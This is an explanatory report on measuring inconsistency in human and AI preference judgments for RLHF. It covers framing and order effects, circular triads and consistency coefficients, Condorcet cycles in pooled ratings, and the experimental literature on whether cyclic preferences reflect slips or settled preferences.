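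In the most extreme case, one person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring its alarms. The same person gave 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. If the two requests are equally harmful, the errors in the two scores add up to 100 points whatever the correct score is.

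The researchers judged the requests to be equally harmful, though no rule of logic makes them so, and this was itself a judgment about the correct answers. An engineer might consider it worse to suppress an automatic shutdown than to ignore an alarm, and talk of maximising power may sound more legitimate. Such differences could justify a small gap, though hardly one of 100 points. The method therefore works without an answer key for how harmful each request is, but it still depends on a correct answer to whether two requests are equally harmful.

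The computer measure doesn't remove the need for this judgment. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, a similar measure correlated at only 0.417 with people's ratings of how close two AI responses were in meaning. That study used different texts and a different measure, so the figure is only a rough guide to PluriHarms.

The analysis also lacks a baseline, because nobody in PluriHarms rated the same request twice. Ghafouri and colleagues also examined another dataset, PRISM, and found 44 cases in which the same person gave identical exchanges scores that differed by 15 to 90 points. Some of the large gaps in PluriHarms would therefore probably have appeared without any change of wording.

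### Choosing, pricing and scoring

People can also contradict themselves when they express a preference in two formats. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked students to choose between paired bets and, separately, to name the lowest price at which they would sell each one. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and otherwise lost $2.

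Of the 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. If a student has one fixed ranking of the bets and prefers more money to less, her choice and her prices cannot both be accurate. The opposite reversal was much rarer, so noise is an unlikely explanation, for the same reason as in the 24-to-6 split.

The two usual ways of collecting feedback on AI responses, scores and direct comparisons, can conflict in a similar way. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected scores from 1 to 7 for individual responses and also asked which of two responses was better. They then checked whether the response with the higher score won the comparison:

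| Scores and comparisons | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5 (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| One gives a tie and the other a winner | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Give opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Bansal and colleagues call all of the disagreements, about 60%, inconsistent, which overstates the number of errors. A seven-point scale is coarse, so a rater can reasonably give two responses a 5 and still prefer one of them. Wang and colleagues found that when two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters still had an overall preference in 45.5% of cases.

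Pairs where the scores and the comparisons pick opposite winners are better evidence of error, but the human rate of 14.2% may partly reflect different tastes, because one group of 13 people gave the scores and a different group of 13 made the comparisons. Only the GPT-3.5 rate comes from a single judge. If its scores and comparisons were meant to measure the same thing, at least one was wrong in 8.9% of pairs.

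The researchers showed GPT-3.5 each pair of responses in both orders, asked it to choose the better one each time, and recorded a tie when its choice changed. This happened in 47.1% of pairs, so many of its ties reflect noise or a position effect rather than a judgment that the responses were equally good.

The response format also affected which AI system seemed better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on comparisons and another on scores, and used each to select the best of 64 responses. When people compared the selected responses with those of a reference system, the comparison-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the score-trained model by 5.3. When people scored the responses individually, the comparison-trained model raised it by 4.3 points and the score-trained model by 5. A developer who used only one format would not have discovered that the result depended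 on the format.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether AI judges are easier to mislead when they compare two responses directly or when they score each one separately. They took the response that a judge had rejected and rewrote it to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering. The judges changed their preference in about 35% of cases with direct comparison, but in only 9% with separate scoring. The researchers intended the rewriting to leave quality unchanged, but the questions were open-ended, so there was no objective way to check this.

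They did have such a check in a second experiment, where a program could test whether responses followed formatting instructions. The judges gave equally good responses the same score in 85% to 93% of cases, but called them a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. Separate scoring was more accurate here because the correct answer was a tie. A format that produces so many equal scores could miss small but real differences.

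### When the wording is evidence

A change of wording can alter a rater's verdict without the rater making a mistake. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that logically equivalent descriptions can convey different information, because people learn something from a speaker's choice of description. For example, speakers are more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it was full earlier, so a listener can reasonably guess that someone has drunk from it.

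The same may be true of requests to an AI model. The wording of the reactor requests is evidence of what the person asking wants to do, and a rater may consider that relevant to harm. Raters may also suspect that someone listed the better response first. In each case the presentation has changed what the rater believes, and her verdict may accurately reflect her preference given those beliefs.

One reply is that a rater can have a good reason for each verdict and still be wrong. If the target is a fact about the items that is the same in both presentations, at least one of two conflicting verdicts is wrong.

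Researchers can also remove the information that order carries. If they choose the order at random and tell the raters so, order is no longer evidence of quality, and a rater who still favours the first response cannot justify it on that basis. This is harder with wording, since people may continue to associate a phrase with the situations in which they usually hear it. It is hardest when the wording is part of the item being rated, as in the reactor requests, because assigning the wordings at random cannot show that the two versions deserve the same score.

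### Inferring what frame-sensitive people prefer

Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how to estimate what people prefer when a feature of the presentation affects some people's choices but not others', assuming the feature really is irrelevant. Their method works even if each person sees only one version, provided that the versions are assigned at random.

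Suppose many raters compare responses A and B. When A comes first, 75% choose it, and when A comes second, 55% do. The method assumes that order does not change anyone's true preference and that nobody is less likely to choose a response because it comes first. If so, 55% of raters would choose A in either order, 25% would choose B in either order, and 20% would choose whichever came first.

Goldin and Reck take the choices of the first two groups as evidence of their true preferences. Among these frame-insensitive raters, 55 out of 80, or 69%, prefer A. We can't tell from the choices of the other 20% which response they prefer, so the share of all raters who prefer A could be anywhere from 55% to 75%, depending on how many of that 20% prefer A.

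To get a single figure for the whole population, researchers need to assume something about these frame-sensitive raters. The simplest assumption is that they have the same mix of preferences as everyone else, which gives 69%. This could easily be false, because inexperienced raters might be more easily swayed by order and also have different tastes.

If researchers know which raters are experienced, they can make the assumption separately within each group. Suppose half of the raters are experienced, and 80% of them choose A when it comes first and 76% when it comes second. For the inexperienced half, the figures are 70% and 34%. The overall percentages are still 75% and 55%, but 79% of frame-insensitive raters favour A in the experienced group and 53% in the inexperienced group. The estimate for the whole population falls from 69% to 66%. This estimate is still wrong if frame-sensitive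 and frame-insensitive raters differ in some way that nobody recorded.

The average error rate doesn't depend on this last assumption. If no frame-sensitive rater is indifferent, each is wrong in one of the two orders, so the error rates for the two orders add up to 20% and average 10%. The assumption does determine which order misleads more people. If 69% of the frame-sensitive raters prefer A, about 6% of all raters choose wrongly when A comes first and about 14% when B does.

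These figures are calculated on the assumption that every rater who ignores the order is correct. They also leave out random slips, which would make some raters switch towards the second response, as the rater in the first example did on six of her 100 pairs. When slips are common, researchers need to repeat questions as well as vary the frame to separate slips from the effects of the frame.

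## Counting the errors that a cycle of preferences implies

Repeated and reworded questions check a rater's verdicts on the same pair, but her verdicts on different pairs can also contradict one another. Any ranking that puts response A over B and B over C also puts A over C, a property called transitivity. If the correct verdicts form a ranking, a cycle of three verdicts (A over B, B over C, and C over A) must therefore contain at least one error.

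The argument fails if the target is not a ranking. The statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith studied such cycles in 1940. According to Iida, in *Ordinality Consistency Test about Items and Notation of a Pairwise Comparison Matrix*, they suggested that a judge might produce cycles because some items are too similar to tell apart, or because the quality being judged does not lie along a single scale. Similar items still have a correct order unless they are exactly tied, but without a single scale there may be no correct ranking. The calculations below assume that one person's true preferences cannot form a cycle.

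### Circular triads and reversals

Suppose the true ranking of five responses, from best to worst, is A, B, C, D, E. A rater compares each of the ten pairs once and cannot report ties. Nine of her verdicts follow the ranking, but she puts E over B. This creates two cycles:

- B over C, C over E, E over B
- B over D, D over E, E over B

Kendall and Babington Smith called a cycle of three items a circular triad. Their measure counts only these because, as *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) notes, every longer cycle in a complete set of comparisons contains one. For example, suppose a rater prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. If she also prefers A to C, then A, C and D form a circular triad. If she prefers C to A, then A, B and C form one.

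The number of wins for each response is enough to calculate the number of triads, t. With n responses, where response i wins s(i) comparisons,

t = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − the sum of s(i)(s(i) − 1)/2 over all responses

Here A wins four comparisons, B and C win two each, and D and E win one each, so t = 10 − (6 + 1 + 1) = 2. Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistency compares t with the largest number of triads possible. For an odd number of responses,

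coefficient = 1 − 24t/(n³ − n)

When the number of responses is even, n³ − 4n replaces n³ − n. The coefficient is 1 when there are no circular triads and 0 when there are as many as possible. Five responses can produce at most five, so this rater's two give a coefficient of 0.6.

Another measure is the smallest number of reversals that would turn the verdicts into a ranking. In this example it is one, since reversing E over B removes both triads. The measure is a lower bound on the number of errors, because correcting every error would also produce a ranking.

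The rater may have made more than one error. If the true ranking were A, C, D, E, B, she would have been right to put E over B but wrong to put B over C and D. If it were E, D, C, B, A, nine of her ten verdicts would be wrong. Without an answer key, we can tell only that she made between one and nine errors. These limits are symmetrical, like those for test-retest disagreement, because reversing the true ranking would make every right verdict wrong and every wrong verdict right.

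The two measures can give very different impressions. In an example from Kendall and Babington Smith's paper, reproduced in software documentation from the University of Tübingen, a dog chose between six foods two at a time. Its 15 choices contained five circular triads, the average number for random choices, which gives a coefficient of 0.375. But four of the five triads included the choice of apple over meat, and reversing that choice and one other is enough to produce a ranking.

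### Comparing the coefficient with chance

A rater who flipped a coin for every pair of five responses would average 2.5 circular triads and a coefficient of 0.5. She would get a coefficient of 0.6 or higher about 47% of the time, so 0.6 is weak evidence of skill. With only five responses, even a perfect coefficient is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Iida reports that random verdicts on five items have a 0.117 probability of containing no circular triads.

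The test becomes more informative as the number of responses, n, grows. If the verdicts were coin flips, the coefficient would average 3/(n + 1) when n is odd and 3/(n + 2) when n is even, which is about 0.09 for 30 responses. A coefficient of 0.6 with that many responses would be strong evidence that the verdicts were not random.

The number of triads can also give an estimate of the error rate. Suppose each verdict has the same probability e of being wrong, independently of the others. If the true order of three responses is A, B, C, a cycle can arise in two ways. Either only the verdict on A and C is wrong, or that verdict is right and the other two are wrong. The probability of a circular triad is therefore

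e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

The expected share of circular triads is half the expected test-retest disagreement under the same assumptions. In the example, two of the ten possible triads are circular, which gives an estimate of e = 0.28 if the rater is right more often than not. Her actual error rate was 0.10. Ten verdicts are too few for a reliable estimate, and even with more data, differences in error rates between pairs would be a problem.

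### Errors that create no cycle

If a rater makes a single error, the number of circular triads depends on how far apart the two responses are in the true ranking. Reversing two responses that are k places apart creates k − 1 triads, one for each response between them. For five responses, the possibilities are:

| Places apart | Number of pairs | Circular triads | Coefficient | Single reversals that restore a ranking |
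|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.0 | None needed |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.4 | 1 |

Four of the ten possible errors can't be detected, because swapping two neighbours produces another consistent ranking. Putting E over A lowers the consistency score the most. A rater who makes only that error scores 0.4, below the average for coin flips, although nine of her ten verdicts are right.

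With more responses, neighbours make up a smaller share of the pairs, but they are the pairs that raters are most likely to get wrong. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which the rewards are equally spaced. If a rater fits this model and misjudges neighbours 20% of the time, she will misjudge responses two places apart about 6% of the time, those three places apart about 1.5% and those four places apart about 0.4%. If she compares every pair of five responses, she will average about one error in ten verdicts, and 79% of her errors will be between neighbours.

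The formula for circular triads would underestimate this rater's errors. On average, 3.4% of triads would be circular, which gives an estimated error rate of 3.5% when the true rate is 10.1%. Asking her every question twice would give an estimate of 9.3%, because a retest can catch errors on close pairs.

Two errors between neighbouring items can together create a cycle. If the correct order is A, B, C from best to worst, and the rater puts B over A and C over B but correctly puts A over C, the three verdicts form a circular triad with two errors. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a circular triad is equally likely to contain one error or two. Reversing one verdict is always enough to break the cycle, so counting the fewest reversals needed misses an error in half of circular triads.

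### Deciding which verdict to reverse

To get a ranking from contradictory verdicts, researchers have to decide which verdicts to overrule. In the worked example, reversing E over B is the only single change that produces a ranking, because it is the only verdict that the two triads share. If the rater had instead put C over A, there would be just one triad, and reversing any of its three verdicts would restore a ranking. The three repairs give the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, so each of these responses comes first in one of them. The verdicts give no reason to prefer one order over the others.

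In a LessWrong essay on making inconsistent preferences consistent, niplav describes two further drawbacks of looking for the smallest repair. The repair can overturn a preference that was not part of any contradiction within its own subset of options, and finding it is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large set. A computer can check all 120 possible rankings of five responses, but 30 responses have more than 10³² rankings.

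A faster alternative is to rank responses by their number of wins, which gives the same order as the Bradley-Terry model when a rater has compared every pair equally often. In the example, this puts A first, B and C tied for second, and D and E tied for last. The single error ties B with C and D with E, even though the rater judged both of those pairs correctly.

Repeating the questions can help identify the weakest verdict. Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker (1995), in *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices*, developed a method that uses repeated questions for decisions about treating cancer of the larynx. It keeps every choice that a person makes the same way each time, and uses those choices to overrule less stable ones. If the rater always put B over C and C over E, but put E over B only two times out of three, the method would place B over E.

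They reason that a stable choice is more likely to be right. If a rater is right 70% of the time on a pair and her errors are independent, three matching answers are about 13 times as likely to be all correct as all wrong. But systematic errors are stable too. If the rater always put E over B because E was longer, repetition would make that choice look as trustworthy as the correct ones. When the stable choices themselves form a cycle, Maas and colleagues recommend reconsidering the data or the assumption of transitivity, since the rater's preferences may really be cyclic.

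### Why a group can cycle when its members do not

Cycles can also appear when researchers pool the verdicts of several raters, even if every rater is consistent. Suppose three raters rank three responses as follows:

| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Of three raters, two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority verdicts form a cycle, known as a Condorcet cycle. If the raters are reporting their own preferences, there may be no errors.

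If the three raters were judging a fact rather than stating a preference, at least three of their nine verdicts would be wrong, because each pair has one correct answer and splits the raters two to one. The cycle raises this minimum to four, because any true ranking contradicts the majority on at least one pair, where two verdicts are then wrong instead of one.

Pooled RLHF data can produce a cycle with even less disagreement. If one rater compares A with B, another compares B with C and a third compares C with A, their verdicts can form a cycle even though each rater judged only one pair. Researchers can attribute a cycle to an individual only if all of its verdicts came from that person.

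Group cycles matter for RLHF because a reward model gives each response a single number, and numbers always form a ranking. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences only if they contain no Condorcet cycle. It also proves that when at least three raters draw their rankings at random from a broad family of distributions, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. The probability is only about 6% for three raters choosing among all rankings of three responses with equal probability.

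Real groups seem to cycle less than random rankings would. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) examined a selection of people's sushi rankings and found that the majority preferences were transitive for every set of three items. *Soft Tournament Equilibrium* (2026) covers 36 sets of preferences from elections, surveys and online votes, each with 4 to 16 options. Majority preferences singled out one best option in 33 sets and a group of three options in each of the others. The paper warns that these cases do not represent all human preferences, and people may agree less about AI responses than about sushi.

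### Treating cycles as noise or as structure

Developers who treat cycles as noise try to remove them or let the reward model average them out. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained their reward models with the Bradley-Terry formula alone, which cannot represent cycles and so averages them out. *ELSPR* (2025) describes a way to reduce cycles in AI judges' verdicts by filtering out the training data that leads to them. Judges trained on the remaining data gave more consistent verdicts that agreed better with people's.

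Others build models that can represent a cycle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, add a term to the difference in rewards:

score(A, B) = r(A) − r(B) + c(A, B)

A positive score means that A is likely to win. The rewards r rank the responses, while c can favour A over B, B over C and C over A. Swapping two responses reverses the sign of c, so the model never prefers each to the other. With Google's small Gemma 2B model, this approach improved results on a test of reward models by 1.23% over earlier methods. The gain could come from the model's extra flexibility, so it does not establish that people's preferences contain cycles.

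If raters' preferences really do form a cycle, no response is best, and a developer must decide what the AI model should produce. Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Google DeepMind, trains two models, each to produce responses that people would prefer to the other's. When A, B and C beat one another in a cycle by equal margins, the solution is to give each response a third of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. A developer who used this method on cycles caused by raters' slips would add variety for no reason.

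The evidence for structure in human raters is thin, partly because few datasets can show it. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that there is no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences. To test the General Preference Model, a method that can represent cycles, *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) had to construct its own data from existing ratings of AI responses. It changed the criterion from one pair to the next, so that A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness and C beat A on honesty. Such data can test whether a model can learn a cycle, but not whether any rater's preferences form one.

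The evidence for AI models is more direct. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether their cycles are random noise around a single ranking. If so, a model that picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. The models broke this rule more often than chance could explain on every dataset tested, and several rankings together predicted their choices better than one.

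Repeated choices made that test possible. Counting triads in a single set of verdicts is less sensitive, and *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) found in simulations that it often misses real departures from a ranking. Each triad uses only three comparisons, and a method that combined information from all the comparisons worked much better.

### Transitivity as a check on annotators

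Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, proposes checking annotators' preferences for cycles instead of asking them the same questions again. Retesting takes time and money, and longer sessions can make annotators tired and careless. If annotators already compare every pair in a set of three items, the check needs no extra questions.

Amidei corrects the share of transitive sets for chance:

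K = (observed share − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

Without ties, six of the eight possible combinations of verdicts on three items are transitive, so the share expected by chance is 0.75. In the worked example, eight of the ten sets of three are transitive, which gives K = 0.2. Amidei considers 0.75 too high for a useful test and recommends allowing ties, which lowers the chance level to 13 out of 27, or 0.48. The 0.48 figure assumes that a random annotator reports a tie a third of the time. For an annotator who rarely reports ties, the chance level would be closer to 0.75.

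The check works only if the data contain the right comparisons. A dataset with one comparison per prompt cannot reveal a cycle. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a collection of preferences between long answers, points out that even three answers to a question may not be enough, because if B beats both A and C, the comparison between A and C cannot create a cycle. Missing comparisons also quickly reduce the number of usable sets of three answers. If a rater sees a random 40% of the pairs, she will judge all three pairs in only 6.4% of these sets.

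Amidei also suggests a way to save work: if an annotator has put A over B and B over C, software could infer A over C without asking her. Her answers could then never form a cycle, which would disable the check, so Amidei recommends first testing annotators' consistency on a sample.

A vague question can make a careful annotator look inconsistent. She might rank A above B and B above C because of their grammar, then C above A because it reads more fluently. Amidei does not regard this as inconsistency, and considers the check less suitable for broad criteria such as overall quality, which raters in RLHF often judge.

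The check also cannot completely replace a retest. A rater who chose a new ranking at random each morning and followed it all day would never produce a cycle within a day, but she would change about half of her answers the next day. Another rater might give the same cyclic answers every time. Pokharel and colleagues found a milder version of this contrast when three small AI models ranked homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment. Llama 3 produced the fewest cycles on all four datasets. Qwen 2.5 produced the most cycles on three of them, yet its final rankings were the most similar from one run to the next on all four.

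## Whether cycles are slips or settled preferences

If a person's true preferences form one fixed ranking, every cycle in her verdicts contains at least one slip. But verdicts can also cycle without a slip, either because her ranking changed between verdicts that were each accurate when she gave them, or because her settled preferences are themselves cyclic. Psychologists and economists have argued for over fifty years about which explanation is right, mostly using evidence from choices between gambles.

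### How a simple rule produces cycles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky described a rule that creates cycles even when followed without slips. Someone comparing two options looks first at the attribute she considers more important. If the options differ on it by more than some threshold, she picks the better one. Otherwise she ignores that attribute and decides by another.

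Tversky tried this with five gambles. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), give the prizes in 2007 dollars:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $28.00 |
| b | 8/24 | $26.60 |
| c | 9/24 | $25.20 |
| d | 10/24 | $23.80 |
| e | 11/24 | $22.40 |

Suppose the chance of winning matters most to a person, but she ignores differences of 2/24 or less. She prefers a to c, and c to e, because the chances are close and the prize is larger. The chances for a and e differ by 4/24, so she prefers e, which completes a cycle.

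If she applies the rule to all ten pairs, she chooses each gamble twice. That gives five circular triads, the maximum, and a coefficient of consistency of 0. Choosing by coin flip would give an average of 0.5. A low coefficient therefore can't show whether a person answered carelessly or followed a rule perfectly.

*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) describes how Tversky ran the experiment. He gave 18 students a short pretest and kept the eight whose answers suggested they might cycle. Each of the eight then chose 20 times between every pair of gambles, over five weekly sessions. Tversky counted a student as preferring whichever gamble she chose more than half the time. By that standard, five of the eight had cyclic preferences, and his statistical test indicated that chance was unlikely to explain them. In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne found an error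 in the test. With a corrected version, only one student's cycles were statistically significant.

### Majority choices can cycle when rankings move

Regenwetter and colleagues make the more basic objection that a person's majority choices may not match her preferences at any single moment. They imagine a professor who meets a student three times a week and always picks the nearer of two places he offers. On Mondays she teaches beside the alumni centre (A), on Wednesdays beside the library (B) and on Fridays beside the coffee shop (C). From nearest to farthest, she ranks them ABC on Monday, BCA on Wednesday and CAB on Friday.

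Over a term she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a cycle, although she ranked the places consistently every day and never made a slip. The three raters in the previous section produced a cycle with the same three rankings, but here one person holds all of them on different days.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore use a different test. Any ranking of three options makes either one or two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A" true. It can't make all three true, or none of them. However often a person moves between rankings, her long-run choice rates must then satisfy

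1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

This is the triangle inequality. The professor's total is exactly 2, so she passes. Someone with a settled cycle who never slips has a total of 3 or 0, depending on the cycle's direction, and fails.

When Regenwetter and colleagues applied the test to Tversky's eight students, six had totals outside the limits for at least one set of three gambles, but only one student's violations were statistically significant. They also examined 107 sets of group data from earlier research and found twelve outside the limits, four of them significantly. At the 5% level, chance alone could produce about five significant results in 107 tests.

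They then repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 students, without a pretest, and added two more sets of gambles. Two of the 54 results violated the limits significantly. They conclude that there is little evidence of cyclic preferences. However, both violations came from the same student, which is harder to attribute to chance than two violations by different people.

Counting cycles would not have singled this student out. Over 20 rounds of choices, the two sets of gambles that failed the test produced 29 and 46 circular triads out of a possible 100, but twelve results that passed had more than 29.

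### Why choice percentages are not enough

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agrees that the evidence for cyclic preferences was weak, but argues that the triangle inequality cannot settle the matter either. The test uses only the percentage of times that a person chose each option, and very different people can have the same percentages. Four imaginary people illustrate the problem:

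| What is true of the person | A over B | B over C | C over A | Do majority choices cycle? | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She moves between three rankings, like the professor | 67% | 67% | 67% | Yes | Passes (2.0) |
| She always has a cyclic preference, in one direction 66% of the time and in the other 34% | 66% | 66% | 66% | Yes | Passes (1.98) |
| She always ranks A, B, C, but slips on 10%, 10% and 30% of the respective choices | 90% | 90% | 30% | No | Fails (2.1) |
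| She has one settled cycle and never slips | 100% | 100% | 100% | Yes | Fails (3.0) |

The first two people look almost identical, although one never has a cyclic preference and the other always does. The third has an ordinary ranking but fails the test because of her slips. Regenwetter and colleagues use the same percentages for a second professor, whose choices could not be explained by movement between rankings. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, points out that a fixed ranking with unequal error rates does explain them. The example requires her to slip most often when comparing her best option with her worst. That is usually the easiest comparison, so such cases may be rare.

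To tell the first two people apart, a researcher has to know which combination of three answers each person gave. The surviving records of Tversky's experiment don't include this information.

### The true-and-error model for three choices

Birnbaum's alternative extends the true-and-error model, which this report introduced for a single repeated question. Three questions with two answers each allow eight patterns of true preference, of which six are rankings and two are cycles, one in each direction. If people answer all three questions twice, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible response patterns.

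The model assigns an unknown share of people to each of the eight true patterns and an error rate to each question. Researchers look for the values that best reproduce how many people gave each of the 64 response patterns. They then refit the model with the shares for both cycles fixed at zero. If the fit becomes much worse, rankings and slips alone explain the responses poorly.

As with a single question, the error rates are estimated mainly from people who change their answers. Asking the questions twice also makes slips much easier to distinguish from settled cycles. Suppose every question has an error rate of 0.10, and a person whose true ranking is A, B, C answers "A over B, B over C, C over A". She has slipped only on the last question, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. To give the same cycle twice, she must make that slip both times and no others, which has a probability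 of 0.0066. A person who truly has the cycle would report it once with a probability of 0.73 and twice with a probability of 0.53. She is therefore nine times as likely as the first person to report the cycle once, and 81 times as likely to report it twice.

This reasoning assumes that true preferences stay fixed within a short session, though they may change between sessions, and that slips are independent. Regenwetter and colleagues' statistical tests assume instead that a person's choices are independent, as if she drew a new ranking for each one. Birnbaum's study of individuals, described below, supports his assumption over theirs. For 21 of the 22 participants, answers differed more between sessions that were further apart. If people drew a new ranking for each choice, the time between sessions would make no difference.

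In the true-and-error model, a "true" preference is simply one that a person reports consistently. If she misreads a gamble the same way every time, her resulting choice counts as her true preference. So did the choices of the few participants who kept picking a plainly worse gamble.

### Three experiments with the same gambles

Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed sets of three gambles to produce cycles. Each gamble had three equally likely prizes, such as these, in pounds:

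| Gamble | Prizes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| X | 15, 15, 3 | 11 |
| Y | 10, 10, 10 | 10 |
| Z | 27, 5, 5 | 12.33 |

Gamble X pays more than gamble Y two thirds of the time, and Y pays more than gamble Z two thirds of the time. If a separate draw decides each prize, Z pays more than X five ninths of the time. Someone who always picks the gamble more likely to pay more will therefore prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

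They gave 11 such triples to 100 people, who made every choice twice. For the triple above, nobody gave the predicted cycle both times, but 26 people gave the opposite one both times, preferring Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z. Slips can hardly explain this, because every ranking of X, Y and Z differs from that cycle on at least one question. Someone whose real preferences formed a ranking would therefore have to make the same slip twice, and for 26% of people to do that, the error rate on some question would have to be about one half.

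Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, found convincing evidence of the opposite cycle in three of the 11 triples, and estimated that 34% to 51% of people truly had it. The average across all 11 triples was 18%. His statistical test rejected purely transitive preferences in eight triples, but the estimated share of cyclic preferences was small in some of these. In later work, he counts four triples with significant violations.

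The triple with the most repeated cycles is also one of two that the model fits badly. Participants ranked the three gambles between the two rounds of choices, which may have influenced their later answers. Fifty-nine people gave one particular cycle in the first round and 39 gave it in the second, but only 26 gave it both times, so for some of them the preference was evidently not very settled.

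In his study of individuals, Birnbaum gave those four triples to 22 people, who answered each question twice in each of 30 sessions. Most people's answers were consistent with transitivity, but seven people showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least part of the time. Fourteen seem to have changed their true preferences during the study. Slips, changing preferences and settled cycles may therefore all occur in one small group, and even in one person.

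Birnbaum then tested the four triples on 260 students, who each answered every question four times. He analysed 40 separately because they often contradicted themselves on repeated questions. Among the other 220, only an estimated 3% of preference patterns were cyclic under the model, about 1% in the direction Butler and Pogrebna predicted and 2% in the other. A version that allowed two error rates for each question gave almost the same result. Eight of the 220 students gave a cycle as their most common response pattern, but only three of them gave that cycle more than five times out of a possible 16.

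Even 3% is more than expected from slips. With an error rate of 0.10 and no cyclic preferences, one or two of the 220 students should repeat a cycle on a given triple in a given round. The actual number was higher than the model's prediction for all four triples in both rounds, and the excess was statistically significant in six of these eight cases.

The 40 less reliable students showed no sign of settled cycles. Their estimated error rates were nearly 0.4, so the model classified their contradictions as slips. But students who err that often would seldom repeat even a settled cycle, so a few such cycles could easily have gone undetected.

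For the same four triples, the estimated share of cyclic preferences was 44% in Butler and Pogrebna's data, 14% in the study of 22 people and 3% in the study of 220. Part of the drop from 44% to 14% was predictable, because these four triples had the most cycles of the original 11, and some of that excess was probably luck. Several of the 22 people began to cycle only after many sessions, which may explain why the shorter study of 220 people found a smaller share. But Butler and Pogrebna's experiment was also short, and it had the highest share. The 220-person study also included choices in which one gamble was clearly better, which may have discouraged people from relying on a simple rule.

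### Using response times

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in the working paper *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, use decision times to help distinguish slips from settled preferences. People tend to be slower and less reliable when two options are almost equally attractive. Slips should therefore be most common among slow choices, and a cycle made up entirely of fast choices is hard to explain by slips.

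Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments. Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro had 60 people choose between 20 pairs of gambles, 48 times each. Kalenscher and colleagues had 30 people choose between ten pairs, 20 times each, in a brain scanner. In a first, rough analysis, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues counted a person's choice as fast if her average time for that pair was below her median time for all choices. Of the cycles in people's majority choices, 54% in the first experiment and 90% in the second involved only fast choices.

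They also devised a stricter test. It counts a preference for A over B as revealed only if, for every time limit t,

number of times she chose A within t ≥ number of times she chose B within t

Suppose a person chooses A over B 60% of the time. If her choices of B are mostly slow, as slips should be, the test indicates that she prefers A. If she chooses B more often than A among her fastest choices, the test doesn't show which she prefers.

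Two participants in the scanner experiment show the difference this makes. One chose a 41% chance of $400 (in experimental currency) over a 38% chance of $425 in 65% of trials, and chose the $425 gamble over a 35% chance of $450 in 90%. But she also chose the $450 gamble over the $400 one in 60% of trials. All three preferences passed the test, so Alós-Ferrer and colleagues count this as a revealed cycle. Another participant's majority choices also formed a cycle, with rates of 55%, 80% and 60%, but one of the three preferences failed the test.

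The stricter test gives these results, averaged across people:

| | Davis-Stober and colleagues | Kalenscher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Possible cycles along which majority choices did cycle | 20.8% | 15.4% |
| Share of those cycles that the stricter test confirmed | 19.2% | 39.6% |
| Possible cycles for which the test revealed every preference | 20.8% | 54.3% |
| Share of those that were cyclic | 19.2% | 13.8% |

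The test therefore cannot show whether most cycles in majority choices are slips or real preferences. Where it does reveal every preference, between about one seventh and one fifth of the results are cyclic. The share also varied widely between people, from none to half in the scanner experiment.

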